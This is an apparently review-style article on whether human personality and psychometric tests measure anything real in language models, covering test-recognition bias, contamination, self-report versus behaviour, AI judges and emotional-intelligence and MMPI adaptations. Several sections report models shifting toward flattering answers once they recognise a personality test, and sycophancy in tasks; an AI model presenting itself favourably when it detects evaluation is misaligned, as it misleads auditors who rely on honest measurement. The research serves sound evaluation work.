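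The 50 per cent mark is easy to misread because the calculation compares the influence of four parts of the prompt with that of one. If all five had equal influence, the artefact share would be 80 per cent. The personas also contained little information about personality. One described a 28-year-old "tech-savvy DIY enthusiast" who likes yoga and street photography, but gave little indication of whether she starts quarrels. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that stronger personas might have reduced the artefact share.

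Changing the task instructions or answer symbols generally affected the answers more than paraphrasing the persona or the item did. The symbols have no bearing on personality, so their effect is clearly an error. The effect of the instructions is less clearly an error, because one of them reveals the test. It begins "You are participating in a psychological evaluation", while another is only a question about how accurately a statement describes the model. Schwager and colleagues treat the two as equivalent.

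A model can also look robust because it ignores part of the prompt. Some of the changes hardly affected Llama 3.2 1B's answers, but the persona had almost no effect on them either. The study didn't test reversing the order of the answer options, although earlier research suggests this could shift answers further. It also included no large or proprietary models.

### More desirable answers when the test is recognisable

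Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire, varying the number of questions per prompt from one to twenty and starting a new conversation each time. The table shows GPT-4's average scores.

| Trait | One question per prompt | Twenty questions per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
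|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

Every trait score moved in the direction people consider desirable. If a regulator required an agreeableness score of at least 4, GPT-4 would fail with one question per prompt and pass with twenty.

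The other models' scores moved in the same direction. When the number of questions per prompt increased from one to ten, the average change was 0.18 human standard deviations for Llama 2, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.98 for Llama 3 and 1.06 for GPT-4. Larger and newer models generally changed more.

Salecha and colleagues attribute this to the models recognising the test. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for GPT-3.5. Asking GPT-4 one question at a time, but telling it that the questions came from a Big Five survey, changed its scores about as much as asking five questions at once.

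Alternatively, GPT-4 may give neutral answers to statements it sees in isolation. With one question per prompt, four of its five scores were close to 3, the middle of the scale. The experiment with the announced survey makes it unlikely that prompt length alone explains the results, but it doesn't show why the announcement changed the answers.

A habit of agreeing explains only part of the change. When the researchers reverse-keyed every item, the change shrank from 1.22 to 0.54 human standard deviations but kept its direction. A stronger habit of agreeing alone would have pushed most of the scores the other way. Paraphrasing the items or changing their order made little difference. The small effect of order is compatible with PERSIST, because reordering items can change individual answers without changing the average over many orders.

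The alphas were above 0.8 for each trait, so they did not reveal the problem. A respondent who gives the desirable answer to every item is very consistent, which produces a high alpha.

O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, found a similar pattern on four health questionnaires. Four OpenAI models from 2024 answered as a random member of the public, seeing either one item at a time or the whole questionnaire. In 14 of 16 comparisons, the models gave healthier answers when they saw the whole questionnaire. For example, GPT-4o's average score on an anxiety scale from 0 to 21 fell from 13.0 to 7.6. But in one comparison, GPT-4o mini reported more alcohol use. O'Malley cautions that the longer prompt could have changed the answers in other ways, such as by encouraging a more clinical tone.

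Okada and colleagues tested nine newer models, three each from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. They gave each model 50 personas and told it either to answer honestly as each persona or to make the best possible impression. With ordinary rating scales, the second instruction moved all five traits in the desirable direction in every model, and all 45 changes were statistically significant. This shows that the models can produce a flattering profile on request, but not that they do so unprompted when they recognise a test.

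The group also tried a format that makes flattering answers harder to give. They paired statements about different traits that are almost equally desirable, such as "Am the life of the party" and "Enjoy wild flights of fantasy", and asked which was more accurate and by how much. Only 4 of the 45 changes remained significant. The scores matched the personas' intended traits somewhat less well, though most correlations were still at least 0.50. The weaker match may be partly because 60 statements give 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons.

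Current models often recognise other kinds of evaluation too, but the problem may be worse with questionnaires because a personality test is easy to identify and the flattering answer is usually obvious.

### What models have learned about published tests

Models' training text probably includes published inventories, their scoring keys and articles on what the scores mean, so a model can learn which answers raise a score and which scores people admire.

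Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested how well 21 models knew the BFI, the Short Dark Triad and questionnaires on values and morality. In one task, a model had to write an item after being given the inventory's name and the item's number. The average similarity in meaning to the real item was 0.31, no better than the 0.32 that a general description of the trait achieves. GPT-5 reached 0.56. When the researchers hid the most important word of an item, GPT-5 supplied it 79 per cent of the time, against an average of 39 per cent. This suggests that some models have memorised much of the wording, but most probably haven't.

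Knowledge of the scoring was much more widespread. The models averaged 0.94 out of 1 on a measure of how accurately they matched items to traits, where guessing on the BFI would give 0.2. When GPT-5 was told to answer an item to get a particular score, it missed by 0.10 points on average, whereas random answers would miss by 1.73 points on a five-point scale.

Han and colleagues interpret these results as contamination from the training data. But a person who has never seen the BFI can also work out that "is talkative" concerns extraversion and that agreeing will raise the score. The scoring tasks therefore show that models can choose their scores, but not that they learned to do so from the published test. The ability matters more to an auditor than its origin. Paraphrasing did not remove the shift that Salecha and colleagues found, so rewording old items is unlikely to solve the problem,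 even if the auditor keeps the items secret.

### What averaging over prompts can repair

People's answers also vary with context. Survey answers change with the order of the response options, and people told to make a good impression change their scores about as much as the models Okada and colleagues tested did. PERSIST and *The Unsampled Truth* included no human respondents, so they can't show that models vary more than people would under the same changes.

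Some earlier studies did compare models with people, and found the models less stable. In *Stick to your Role!*, the values that models' personas expressed were less stable from one conversation topic to another than people's values are, even though the design of the comparison favoured the models. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) also found that models' scores fluctuated more on repeated testing than human results would suggest.

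An auditor can reduce such fluctuations by averaging over many prompts. If the scores from any two prompts correlate at ρ across models, the reliability of an average over n prompts is

reliability = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If scores from different prompts correlate at 0.40, averaging over 10 prompts gives a reliability of 4/4.6, or 0.87. *Humanizing LLMs* (2025) reports that Huang and colleagues tried 2,500 combinations of instructions, item wordings, languages, answer labels and orders. Okada and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues for the finding that scores can be fairly stable under extensive resampling. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5's trait scores had standard deviations of 0.16 to 0.37 over 20 repetitions. Changing the temperature or the amount of reasoning affected the spread of models' scores but hardly changed the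 averages.

Averaging works on errors that differ from prompt to prompt. The score from prompt p can be written as

score_p = θ + c + e_p

where θ is the model's trait level, e_p is the error specific to that prompt, and c is an error that all the prompts share. Averaging over more prompts shrinks the contribution of e_p towards zero and leaves c as it was. If every prompt is recognisable as a personality test, any resulting shift towards desirable answers is part of c.

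In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), six models played patients from published cases whose real scores were known, and filled in a questionnaire on eating disorders in 50 separate conversations. For five of the models, the scores typically varied by only 2 to 4 per cent, and 30 per cent of the items in a given condition received the same answer all 50 times. The scores were still higher than those of the real patients, and another 50 conversations would have made them more precise without correcting the error.

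Mixing different kinds of prompt doesn't solve this either. GPT-4's average agreeableness score across prompts with one question and prompts with twenty is about 4.0, but the model scored 3.6 in one condition and 4.4 in the other. A different mix would give a different average, and the data don't show which mix is right. An auditor can't rely on the ranking of models either, because recognising a test raises some models' scores more than others'. In Salecha and colleagues' experiments, the increase was almost six times as large for GPT-4 as for Llama 2.

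An average score can also hide how a system scores under the conditions that matter to a particular product. *PTCBENCH* (2026) found that scores were stable under neutral conditions but changed when the prompt described a location or an event. The changes were moderate for plain language models and much larger for some agent systems, which use models to carry out tasks. In one such system, AutoGen, the conscientiousness score fell by nearly 20 points on the benchmark's scale for several of the locations.

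In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played characters in long conversations and described themselves on questionnaires, while observers separately rated how strongly the character came through. For the most pronounced characters, the self-reports rose by an average of 0.20 points between the 6th and 18th turns, while the observers' ratings fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on how the prompt described the character. Averaging more self-reports would not have revealed this decline.

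## Test scores compared with behaviour

In the 18-model study, the same prompt shaped each character's questionnaire answers and its social media posts, so comparing the two can't show whether a questionnaire predicts how a chatbot will treat its users. Later researchers compared scores with behaviour in models that had no assigned character. Most found little or no relation, although questions about one specific behaviour predicted behaviour better than personality tests did.

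Some researchers rank many models by test score and by behaviour, and check whether the two rankings agree. Others take one model, vary its settings, and check whether its behaviour changes along with its answers. A regulator who wants to use a questionnaire to tell safer models from less safe ones needs the rankings to agree.

### Sexism, racism and morality

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models three established tests and paired each test with a task people might give a chatbot.

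| Test | Example item | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent Sexism Inventory (22 items) | "Women are too easily offended." | Write reference letters for 24 women and 24 men |
| Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale (8 items) | "Over the past few years, blacks have gotten less than they deserve." (reverse-keyed) | Recommend neighbourhoods in ten US cities to Black and white users |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire (30 items) | "Justice is the most important requirement for a society." | Give advice on 227 moral dilemmas |

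The models ranged from Gemma 3 1B to Mistral Large 123B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each answered every item separately, in five runs.

Reliability was moderate. When the researchers reworded the items, most models kept their answers about as often as 144 Americans who took both versions did. Ending the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon left at least 75 per cent of the answers unchanged in most cases. Reversing the order of the answer options had a much larger effect, with Qwen 2.5 7B repeating only 19 per cent of its answers on the sexism test.

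Scores on the different tests also correlated with one another roughly as they do in people. Sexism scores correlated with racism scores (0.47), and respect for authority correlated with benevolent sexism, the view that women are pure and need men's protection (0.43). Concern for fairness correlated negatively with hostile sexism (−0.37). With 17 models, all three correlations fall short of the roughly 0.48 needed for statistical significance on the usual two-sided test, so they are weak evidence of convergent validity.

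For the housing task, Jung and colleagues gave each neighbourhood an opportunity index based on seven statistics, including income, rent and unemployment. A model's racism score on the task was the average index of the neighbourhoods it recommended to white users minus the average for Black users. For the letters, they counted words from five categories, such as "communal" words (warm, caring) and "ability" words (talent, brilliant). For each category they calculated

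odds = category words / all other words

and divided the odds in letters for one sex by the odds in letters for the other, so that a ratio above 1 means the model followed the stereotype. The sexism score was the average of the five ratios. For the dilemmas, they counted how often the advice favoured a given moral value, such as loyalty.

None of the tests predicted behaviour. Scores for sexism and racism correlated negatively with behaviour in the tasks, from weakly to strongly, and the correlations for the five moral values were negative or weakly positive. Within model families, larger models tended to score lower for racism on the questionnaire but show more racial bias when recommending neighbourhoods. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the gap between the neighbourhoods recommended to white and Black users rose from 0.86 in the 7-billion-parameter model to 1.83, 2.66 and then 3.21 in the 72-billion-parameter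 model. A regulator who screened models with the questionnaire would have tended to favour those that recommended poorer neighbourhoods to Black users.

Differences in ability could explain part of this reversal. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, had an average gap of only 0.01, but any model that can't connect a user's race with the character of a neighbourhood will look fair on this task. Larger models may be better at both picking up the stereotype and recognising which questionnaire answer people approve of. Jung and colleagues suggest another cause, that blunt statements about women or Black people trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter doesn't.

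The result for sexism is less secure than the one for racism. The published list of communal words includes "her" and "him" but not "his". Since "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", letters about women will usually contain more of the listed words than otherwise identical letters about men. A ratio of 3.5 for communal words and 1 for the other four categories would give an average of 1.5, and the models' scores ranged only from 1.42 to 1.75. The ranking of models by sexism may therefore partly reflect how often they use pronouns.

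### Questions written for language models

A test of human prejudice or personality might fail because its concepts don't describe how language models differ. Contreras designed the instrument about models' own habits to check this explanation. It contains 240 direct statements, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for", and 60 short scenarios with four possible replies each.

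Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each item 30 times, each time in a new conversation, and Contreras averaged the answers. None of the five factors in the answers, listed below, correlated reliably with any of the Big Five, so the instrument did not just reproduce the human traits under other names.

To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 casual user requests, such as one for restaurant recommendations, which gives a model the chance to be opinionated. Each model replied to each request five times, producing 2,500 replies. A group of 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies on all five factors, giving 906 ratings. Three language models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6) acted as AI judges and scored the full set of replies, except that none scored replies from its own developer's models. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

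| Factor | A high score means that the model | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and AI judges | Human ratings and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | adapts to the user and engages | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | stays within the request and withholds judgement | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | is cautious and refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
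| Boldness | is original and opinionated | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | adds disclaimers, introductions and offers | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The instrument has high internal consistency, with alphas of at least 0.93, but its average correlation with human ratings is 0.09 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). People and AI judges agreed with each other more closely, at 0.51, so the models differed in ways that observers could see.

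Noise in the human ratings can't explain the low correlation. The ratings of guardedness had a reliability of 0.62, so a perfect test could still correlate with them at √0.62, or about 0.79, but the observed correlation was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick's self-report score for guardedness was slightly below the average for all models, while people rated it almost two standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6's self-report score was far below average, and people rated it slightly above average.

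Verbosity is the partial exception. The reliability of its human ratings was only 0.31, which limits any correlation with them to about 0.56, so the observed 0.40 is a large part of what was possible. But with 25 models the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. Self-reported verbosity correlated at 0.12 with words per reply and at 0.35 with the number of unrequested offers of further help. A model's description of itself as wordy may therefore help predict its habit of adding extras, but it hardly predicts the length of its answers.

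Human vocabulary may contribute to the gap between self-report and behaviour, but it can't be the only cause, because even the models' answers to questions about their own habits mostly failed to predict those habits. Contreras suspects that training shapes how models describe themselves without making their behaviour match the description.

The questionnaire format is another possible cause, because a model may respond to a rating scale differently from how it talks to users. The five factors may also be part of the problem, because Contreras built them from statements that models tended to endorse together, whether or not those statements predicted behaviour. Responsiveness draws on 11 of the 12 habits the items were written to cover, so it looks like a general measure of how favourably a model describes itself. A narrower question about one habit might predict behaviour better.

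The behavioural sample is also small, with only four requests aimed at each factor. When Contreras used only the replies to the four requests for each factor, the average correlation between self-report and human ratings fell to 0.01, but there were too few ratings per model for this figure to mean much. Contreras released a 100-item version of the instrument for research but warns against using it to certify models as safe or to choose between them.

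### AI judges as a validation criterion

Human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers often have a language model rate other models' replies. For responsiveness, self-reports on the questionnaire correlated at 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's. A developer who validated the questionnaire against AI judges alone could therefore wrongly conclude that it predicts responsive behaviour fairly well.

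The judges and the tested models may have learned the same idea of a good assistant, since their developers train them in similar ways. A tested model can then describe itself in those terms, and a judge can give high ratings to replies that fit them. Using several judges doesn't remove a bias they all share, and checking whether they agree doesn't reveal it.

Superficial features did not explain the judges' ratings of responsiveness. The ratings still correlated at 0.67 with self-reports after Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks. The judges did rely on length when rating verbosity. Their ratings correlated at 0.87 with the number of words, compared with 0.44 for people.

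The evidence for a shared bias comes from one of five factors and a single significance test (p = 0.04), uncorrected for multiple comparisons. The judges also rated over eight times as many replies as people did, so their averages contain less noise. Correcting for noise in both the self-reports and the human ratings raises the correlation between them from 0.18 to 0.26, closing only a small part of the gap.

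Contreras also checked whether a single quality could underlie the self-reports, the human ratings and the judges' ratings. If so, self-reports and human ratings should have a correlation of at least 0.31 (0.53 × 0.59). The observed correlation is only 0.18, but with 25 models the shortfall could be due to chance. A shared bias is therefore a plausible danger that still needs testing with more models.

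An auditor can check an AI judge by comparing a sample of its decisions with human ones. Jung and colleagues used GPT-4o to decide whether each piece of moral advice supported a given action. Two of the researchers labelled 100 answers, and GPT-4o's labels matched theirs 88 per cent of the time. Whether advice favours reporting a colleague is a much clearer question than whether a reply is responsive, so the auditor would have to repeat the check for each quality being judged.

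### Replies to real questions

Contreras wrote the user requests for that experiment. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* instead uses 104 real questions from chatbot conversations, Reddit and an advice column. The questions, with five possible replies to each, come from an existing dataset. In an earlier study, 681 people rated how close each reply was to their own thinking and filled in questionnaires about their personality and values. If people high in agreeableness tended to identify with a reply, the dataset links that reply to agreeableness.

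The researchers gave eight open models, with 4 to 235 billion parameters, two questionnaires about the Big Five and two about values such as security and achievement. They then calculated how probable each model found the 520 replies. For each trait or value *c*, they computed

score(c) = average over questions of the average log P(reply | question)

using only the replies linked to *c*. This gave them two rankings of the same traits for each model, one from a questionnaire and one from the replies. The table shows how well the rankings agreed on average.

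| Rankings compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Values: 40-item and 21-item questionnaires | 0.74 |
| Values: 40-item questionnaire and replies | 0.31 |
| Values: 21-item questionnaire and replies | 0.28 |
| Big Five: 44-item and 10-item questionnaires | 0.77 |
| Big Five: 44-item questionnaire and replies | 0.26 |
| Big Five: 10-item questionnaire and replies | 0.11 |

The questionnaires agreed well with each other on a model's strongest traits, but its replies often showed different ones. An auditor who saw only the questionnaires might miss this. For individual models, the correlation between the Big Five questionnaires and the replies ranged from −0.80 to 0.90. With only five traits to rank, correlations can easily vary this much by chance, so the averages are more informative.

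The researchers used the human data to test one objection, that the replies and the questionnaires measure different things. They worked out the links between replies and traits from four-fifths of the people, then checked them on the remaining fifth. Those people identified more with replies that matched their own questionnaire results, so for people the two methods overlap in what they measure.

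Even with this check, the human and model measurements differ, because people said which replies resembled their thinking, while the researchers measured how likely the models were to produce them. A long reply also has a lower total probability than a short one, because each additional token reduces it. Dividing by the number of tokens changed some of the correlations, but the replies still agreed with the questionnaires significantly less than the questionnaires agreed with each other.

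The study also offers an explanation for the high reliability of questionnaires. The models gave similar answers to questionnaire items about the same trait, but their replies in conversation did not show this consistency. Unlike real conversations, questionnaire items usually make it obvious which trait they are about. When the researchers rewrote the items to hide the trait, the models' answers became less consistent. A high alpha can therefore come partly from a model's ability to recognise which items belong together. This is compatible with Contreras's explanation, since a model has to recognise what an item is about before it can give the answer that suits a helpful assistant.

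### Predicting changes within one model

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, looked for a relation between self-report and behaviour inside each model. (They are a different group from the one that tested models' knowledge of published questionnaires.) They gave 12 instruction-tuned models the BFI and a questionnaire on self-regulation, then had them do four kinds of task:

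- In a card game, a model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, which measures risk-taking.
- In a word-sorting task, it pairs names from different social groups with good and bad attributes, which measures stereotyping.
- On factual questions, it states its confidence before and after reviewing its answer, which measures honesty about what it knows.
- On moral dilemmas, it answers once, then again after a user has disagreed, which measures sycophancy.

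They ran everything with three ordinary system prompts, three temperatures and three repetitions, giving 27 results per model. Then they checked whether, for example, a model took more risks under the settings where it described itself as more extraverted.

Only about 24 per cent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent went in the direction found in research on people, about the rate expected by chance. Larger models did somewhat better. Across all links, 82 per cent went in the human direction in Qwen3 235B, 68 per cent in GPT-4o and 64 per cent in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only the Qwen result was clearly above chance.

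This design could miss a real relation between test scores and behaviour, because small changes to the prompt and sampling temperature may hardly alter a model's dispositions. If the dispositions stay nearly constant, the variation in scores will be mostly noise. The scores might still distinguish one model from another, and the studies that compared models directly are better evidence on that point.

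The Big Five also predict single behaviours weakly in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Much of the same team therefore tried more specific questions in a follow-up, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). They adapted the theory of planned behaviour, which predicts what people do from their intentions, attitudes, sense of control and sense of what others expect. For example, they asked the model whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in a particular game, rather than whether it is cautious. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

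The study tested 11 models under 54 combinations of settings. In the first experiment, each model answered the questions and then did the task in the same conversation. The table shows the average correlations within models, using the aspect of the theory that best predicted each task.

| Task | Specific questions | Best Big Five trait |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | 0.07 |
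| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.06 |

Averaged over these three tasks and several kinds of question, the correlation was 0.40, within the range found in people. Of 88 correlations between a Big Five trait and a task, only three were significant, and two of those were in the wrong direction. Both kinds of questionnaire were tested against the same behaviour, so the difference suggests that the Big Five predict poorly in large part because they are so general. The difference also qualifies the conclusion that models' statements about themselves are uninformative.

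When a model answers a questionnaire and performs a task in the same conversation, its answers are still part of its input when it starts the task, and it may simply act consistently with them. Users normally start a new conversation that doesn't contain the questionnaire, so an auditor needs to know whether the answers predict behaviour there. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations. The relation between answers and behaviour remained for stereotyping and honesty but largely disappeared for sycophancy.

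When the models were run with the same settings in a new conversation, their stereotyping was almost identical, their honesty was partly the same, and their sycophancy tended to reverse, so that settings with more sycophancy in one conversation had less in the other. Kocielnik and colleagues consider this consistent with sycophancy depending on the text already in the conversation. Before attributing a failed prediction to the test, an auditor should therefore check whether the behaviour itself repeats in a new conversation.

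Stereotyping was consistently related to models' stated intention to avoid bias, but in the opposite direction to the one an auditor might expect. In the first experiment, models gave more stereotyped answers under the settings in which they stated a stronger intention (a correlation of −0.59). Kocielnik and colleagues had predicted this from research on people who try hard to suppress a bias. A dependable negative correlation can be as useful for prediction as a positive one if the auditor knows its direction.

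The direction of the correlation differed between models, however. For honesty, the average correlation was 0.67, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was −0.73. An auditor would therefore have to observe a new model's behaviour before interpreting its answers, which removes much of the advantage of using a questionnaire.

### Personality prompts and their effect on behaviour

Besides comparing models' scores with their behaviour, researchers have tried to change both with persona prompts. Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable, or to be good at self-regulation, and then repeated the questionnaires, the sycophancy task and the card game.

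Giving the model a persona changed its self-reports a great deal but hardly changed its behaviour. In one analysis, an increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model was using the agreeable persona by about 52, while the same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by 1.03. Across three ways of writing the persona, the largest multiplier for sycophancy was 1.38, and risk-taking didn't reliably indicate the self-regulation persona in any of the three.

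Fitz and colleagues found much larger effects on behaviour. They gave five models, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, system prompts made up of the adjectives from the 18-model study, each with "extremely" in front of it. They then ran the models on standard benchmarks. MMLU tests general knowledge, TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and ETHICS tests basic moral judgement. The table gives changes in accuracy compared with a neutral prompt.

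| Prompted personality | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Low conscientiousness | Losses of 20 to 40 on safety benchmarks, and substantial losses on MMLU |
| High conscientiousness | Questions about duties in ETHICS: +3.5 for GPT-4.1, +6.9 for Llama 3 70B |
| High extraversion | TruthfulQA: −4.6 for GPT-4.1, −6.8 for Llama 4, −9.4 for Llama 3 |
| Low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism | Everyday moral questions in ETHICS: −26.4 for GPT-4.1, −22.0 for Llama 3 70B. MMLU: losses below 3 |

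The combined personality in the last row is the most worrying result because the models' moral judgement became much worse while their general knowledge remained nearly intact. Anyone who checked only such a chatbot's factual answers would not notice the change.

The prompts may explain why these effects are so much larger than the ones Han and colleagues found. The low-conscientiousness prompt describes the model as extremely careless, negligent and lazy, and a model can follow that description by choosing wrong answers. An agreeable persona contains no comparable instruction to give way on a moral dilemma. Fitz and colleagues also used only one form of prompt and acknowledge that small changes to it might produce quite different results. They include WMDP, a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, among the safety benchmarks that got worse under low conscientiousness, but a lower score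 on it means that the model gave fewer correct answers about dangerous subjects, which does not suggest that it became less safe.

Even if these results are correct, they don't show that a personality score predicts behaviour. Fitz and colleagues gave the IPIP-NEO to the prompted models and found that the scores moved towards 1, 3 or 5 as intended, so the same prompt changed both the score and the benchmark result. An auditor who compares models under the same neutral prompt can't rely on that common cause. The invented figures below show why this difference matters.

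| Model | Conscientiousness score, neutral prompt | Benchmark accuracy, neutral prompt | Conscientiousness score, "careless" prompt | Benchmark accuracy, "careless" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 | 75% | 1.4 | 45% |
| B | 4.4 | 80% | 1.2 | 50% |
| C | 4.2 | 75% | 1.0 | 45% |

The careless prompt lowers every model's test score by 3.2 points and its accuracy by 30 percentage points. Score and accuracy correlate at 0.98 across all six results, but at zero across the three models with a neutral prompt, where the model with the highest score is less accurate than the model with the middle score. The high overall correlation comes from the prompt's effect on both measures, so it doesn't show that models with higher scores are more accurate.

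The large effects still matter for an audit because a company can write such a personality into its product's system prompt. Fitz and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests with hostile persona prompts. An auditor can do this by measuring the behaviour under each prompt, without giving the model a personality questionnaire.

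## Ability tests, clinical questionnaires and tests written for AI

A model can describe itself as admirable on a personality questionnaire without behaving that way. Other instruments might avoid this problem. Ability tests have right answers, and some clinical questionnaires include scales that detect careless or dishonest responding. Researchers have also begun to write tests for AI systems, usually with short scenarios in which the model chooses between actions or replies.

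### Emotional-intelligence tests

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times. The human averages used for comparison come from the studies in which psychologists first validated the tests.

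| Test | What the respondent chooses | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | The most effective action in an upsetting situation | 78% | 52% |
| STEU | The emotion a situation probably causes | 78% | 60% |
| GEMOK-Blends | The two emotions a character feels in a longer story | 85% | 67% |
| GECo Regulation | Thoughts they would have when upset at work | 86% | 56% |
| GECo Management | What they would do about a colleague's or client's emotion | 75% | 45% |

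The models averaged 81 per cent and people 56 per cent. *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) had already reported a similar advantage for models.

An answer on these tests is correct if experts or a psychological theory favour it. The STEU, for example, relies on appraisal theory, which explains emotions by how a person evaluates a situation. The results are good evidence that the models can apply this kind of knowledge, and Schlegel and colleagues mostly limit their claim to that. But they also suggest that an AI system can reliably perform at its best in every interaction, which multiple-choice answers can't show. People who know more about emotions come across as warmer and more competent in conflicts at work, but Schlegel and colleagues did not check whether models with higher scores treat upset users better.

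The same score may also mean different things for people and models. On GECo Regulation, people choose which two of four thoughts they would have. Guessing earns 50 per cent on average, so the human average of 56 per cent is barely above chance. Somebody may know that blaming the boss won't help and still admit to doing it, so a person's score reflects habits as well as knowledge. A model without such habits can choose the two sensible thoughts. The right answer is also the admirable one, so the test separates ability from social desirability less well than a mathematics exam would.

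The models may also have seen some of the test items in training, because the full item lists of the STEM, STEU and GEMOK-Blends are in online supplements to journal articles. Schlegel and colleagues don't discuss this among their limitations, but their results allow a rough check. They couldn't print the GECo Regulation items for copyright reasons, yet the models' lead was 30 percentage points on that test and only 18 to 26 on the three with online lists. If memorised items explained the whole lead, it would more likely be larger on those three. The check is weak because the tests differ in other ways and the training data may include copyrighted text.

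New items would be a better check. Schlegel and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests, and human raters found 88 per cent of the new scenarios not very similar to any original. They then gave both versions to 467 people. The average scores were almost the same (62 per cent on the originals and 63 per cent on the new versions), but scores on some individual tests differed widely, in both directions. People scored 93 per cent on the new STEM and 69 per cent on the original, but 47 per cent on the new GEMOK-Blends and 68 per cent on the original. Only people took the new versions, so the models' advantage on unfamiliar items is unknown.

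### Questions that are hard for people but easy for models

Item response theory, a standard method in psychometrics, gives a precise meaning to the idea that an ability score should mean the same in two groups. In a common version, the probability of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the respondent's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates stronger respondents from weaker ones. A model and a person with the same θ have the same chance of answering an item correctly only if a and b are the same for both, which is what measurement invariance means for ability tests.

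Across 105 items, the share of people who answered correctly correlated at 0.46 with the share of correct answers from the models. Schlegel and colleagues suggest that people and models may use the clues in the text in a similar way. But with a correlation of this size, many items could still be hard for people and easy for models, or the reverse. The correlation may also understate the similarity, because the models answered many items correctly nearly every time, which reduced the variation in their scores.

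The size of a model's lead over people depends on which items are in the test, because items differ in difficulty. Suppose people get 80 per cent of questions about simple emotions right and 40 per cent of those about mixed emotions, while a model gets 70 and 90 per cent. On a test with 15 simple questions and 5 mixed ones, people score 70 per cent and the model 75. With 5 simple questions and 15 mixed ones, people score 50 per cent and the model 85. The lead grows from 5 points to 35, although neither the people nor the model have changed in ability.

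Item difficulty was also very similar across the six models, with an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement) of 0.88, so their results are more like repeated measurements of one respondent than independent confirmations.

### The MMPI and its validity scales

The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI) is a questionnaire of 567 true-or-false statements that psychologists use to assess personality and mental disorders. In *MindShift*, Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025) adapted it for language models. They used 15 scales for traits such as depression, anxiety and anger, together with the lie, infrequency and defensiveness scales, which help to judge whether the answers are plausible. They concluded that the MMPI is "a valid tool for assessing personality traits in large language models".

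The researchers gave each model 100 short character descriptions from PersonaChat, the collection used in the 18-model study, and added statements meant to raise or lower one trait. One statement for depression was "I negatively evaluate my own prospects and abilities and have no illusions about success". In large instruction-tuned models, the strongest statements moved the score in the expected direction 98 to 100 per cent of the time. The alphas were mostly around 0.8, similar to those for people.

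As in the adjective experiments in the 18-model study, the prompts overlap in meaning with the test items, which weakens the evidence. The results provide no evidence that a model without such a prompt has anything resembling depression.

The scores also lack their usual clinical meaning. Vasiliuk and colleagues converted them with the standard formula

T = 50 + 10 × (x − μ) / σ

where x is the raw score, but they took the average μ and standard deviation σ from 41 language models playing characters. A T-score of 70 therefore means two standard deviations above the average simulated character. If all the models exaggerated their characters' anxiety, the average would rise with them and the T-scores would hide the exaggeration.

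The MMPI's validity scales are more promising for an auditor. Two of them detect inconsistent answers. True Response Inconsistency identifies respondents who agree with contradictory statements. It flagged Falcon 7B Instruct, which answered "true" to 96 per cent of the statements. Variable Response Inconsistency compares answers to pairs of related statements. Models with high scores on it also had untrustworthy alphas, though this is partly inevitable because inconsistent answers lower alpha.

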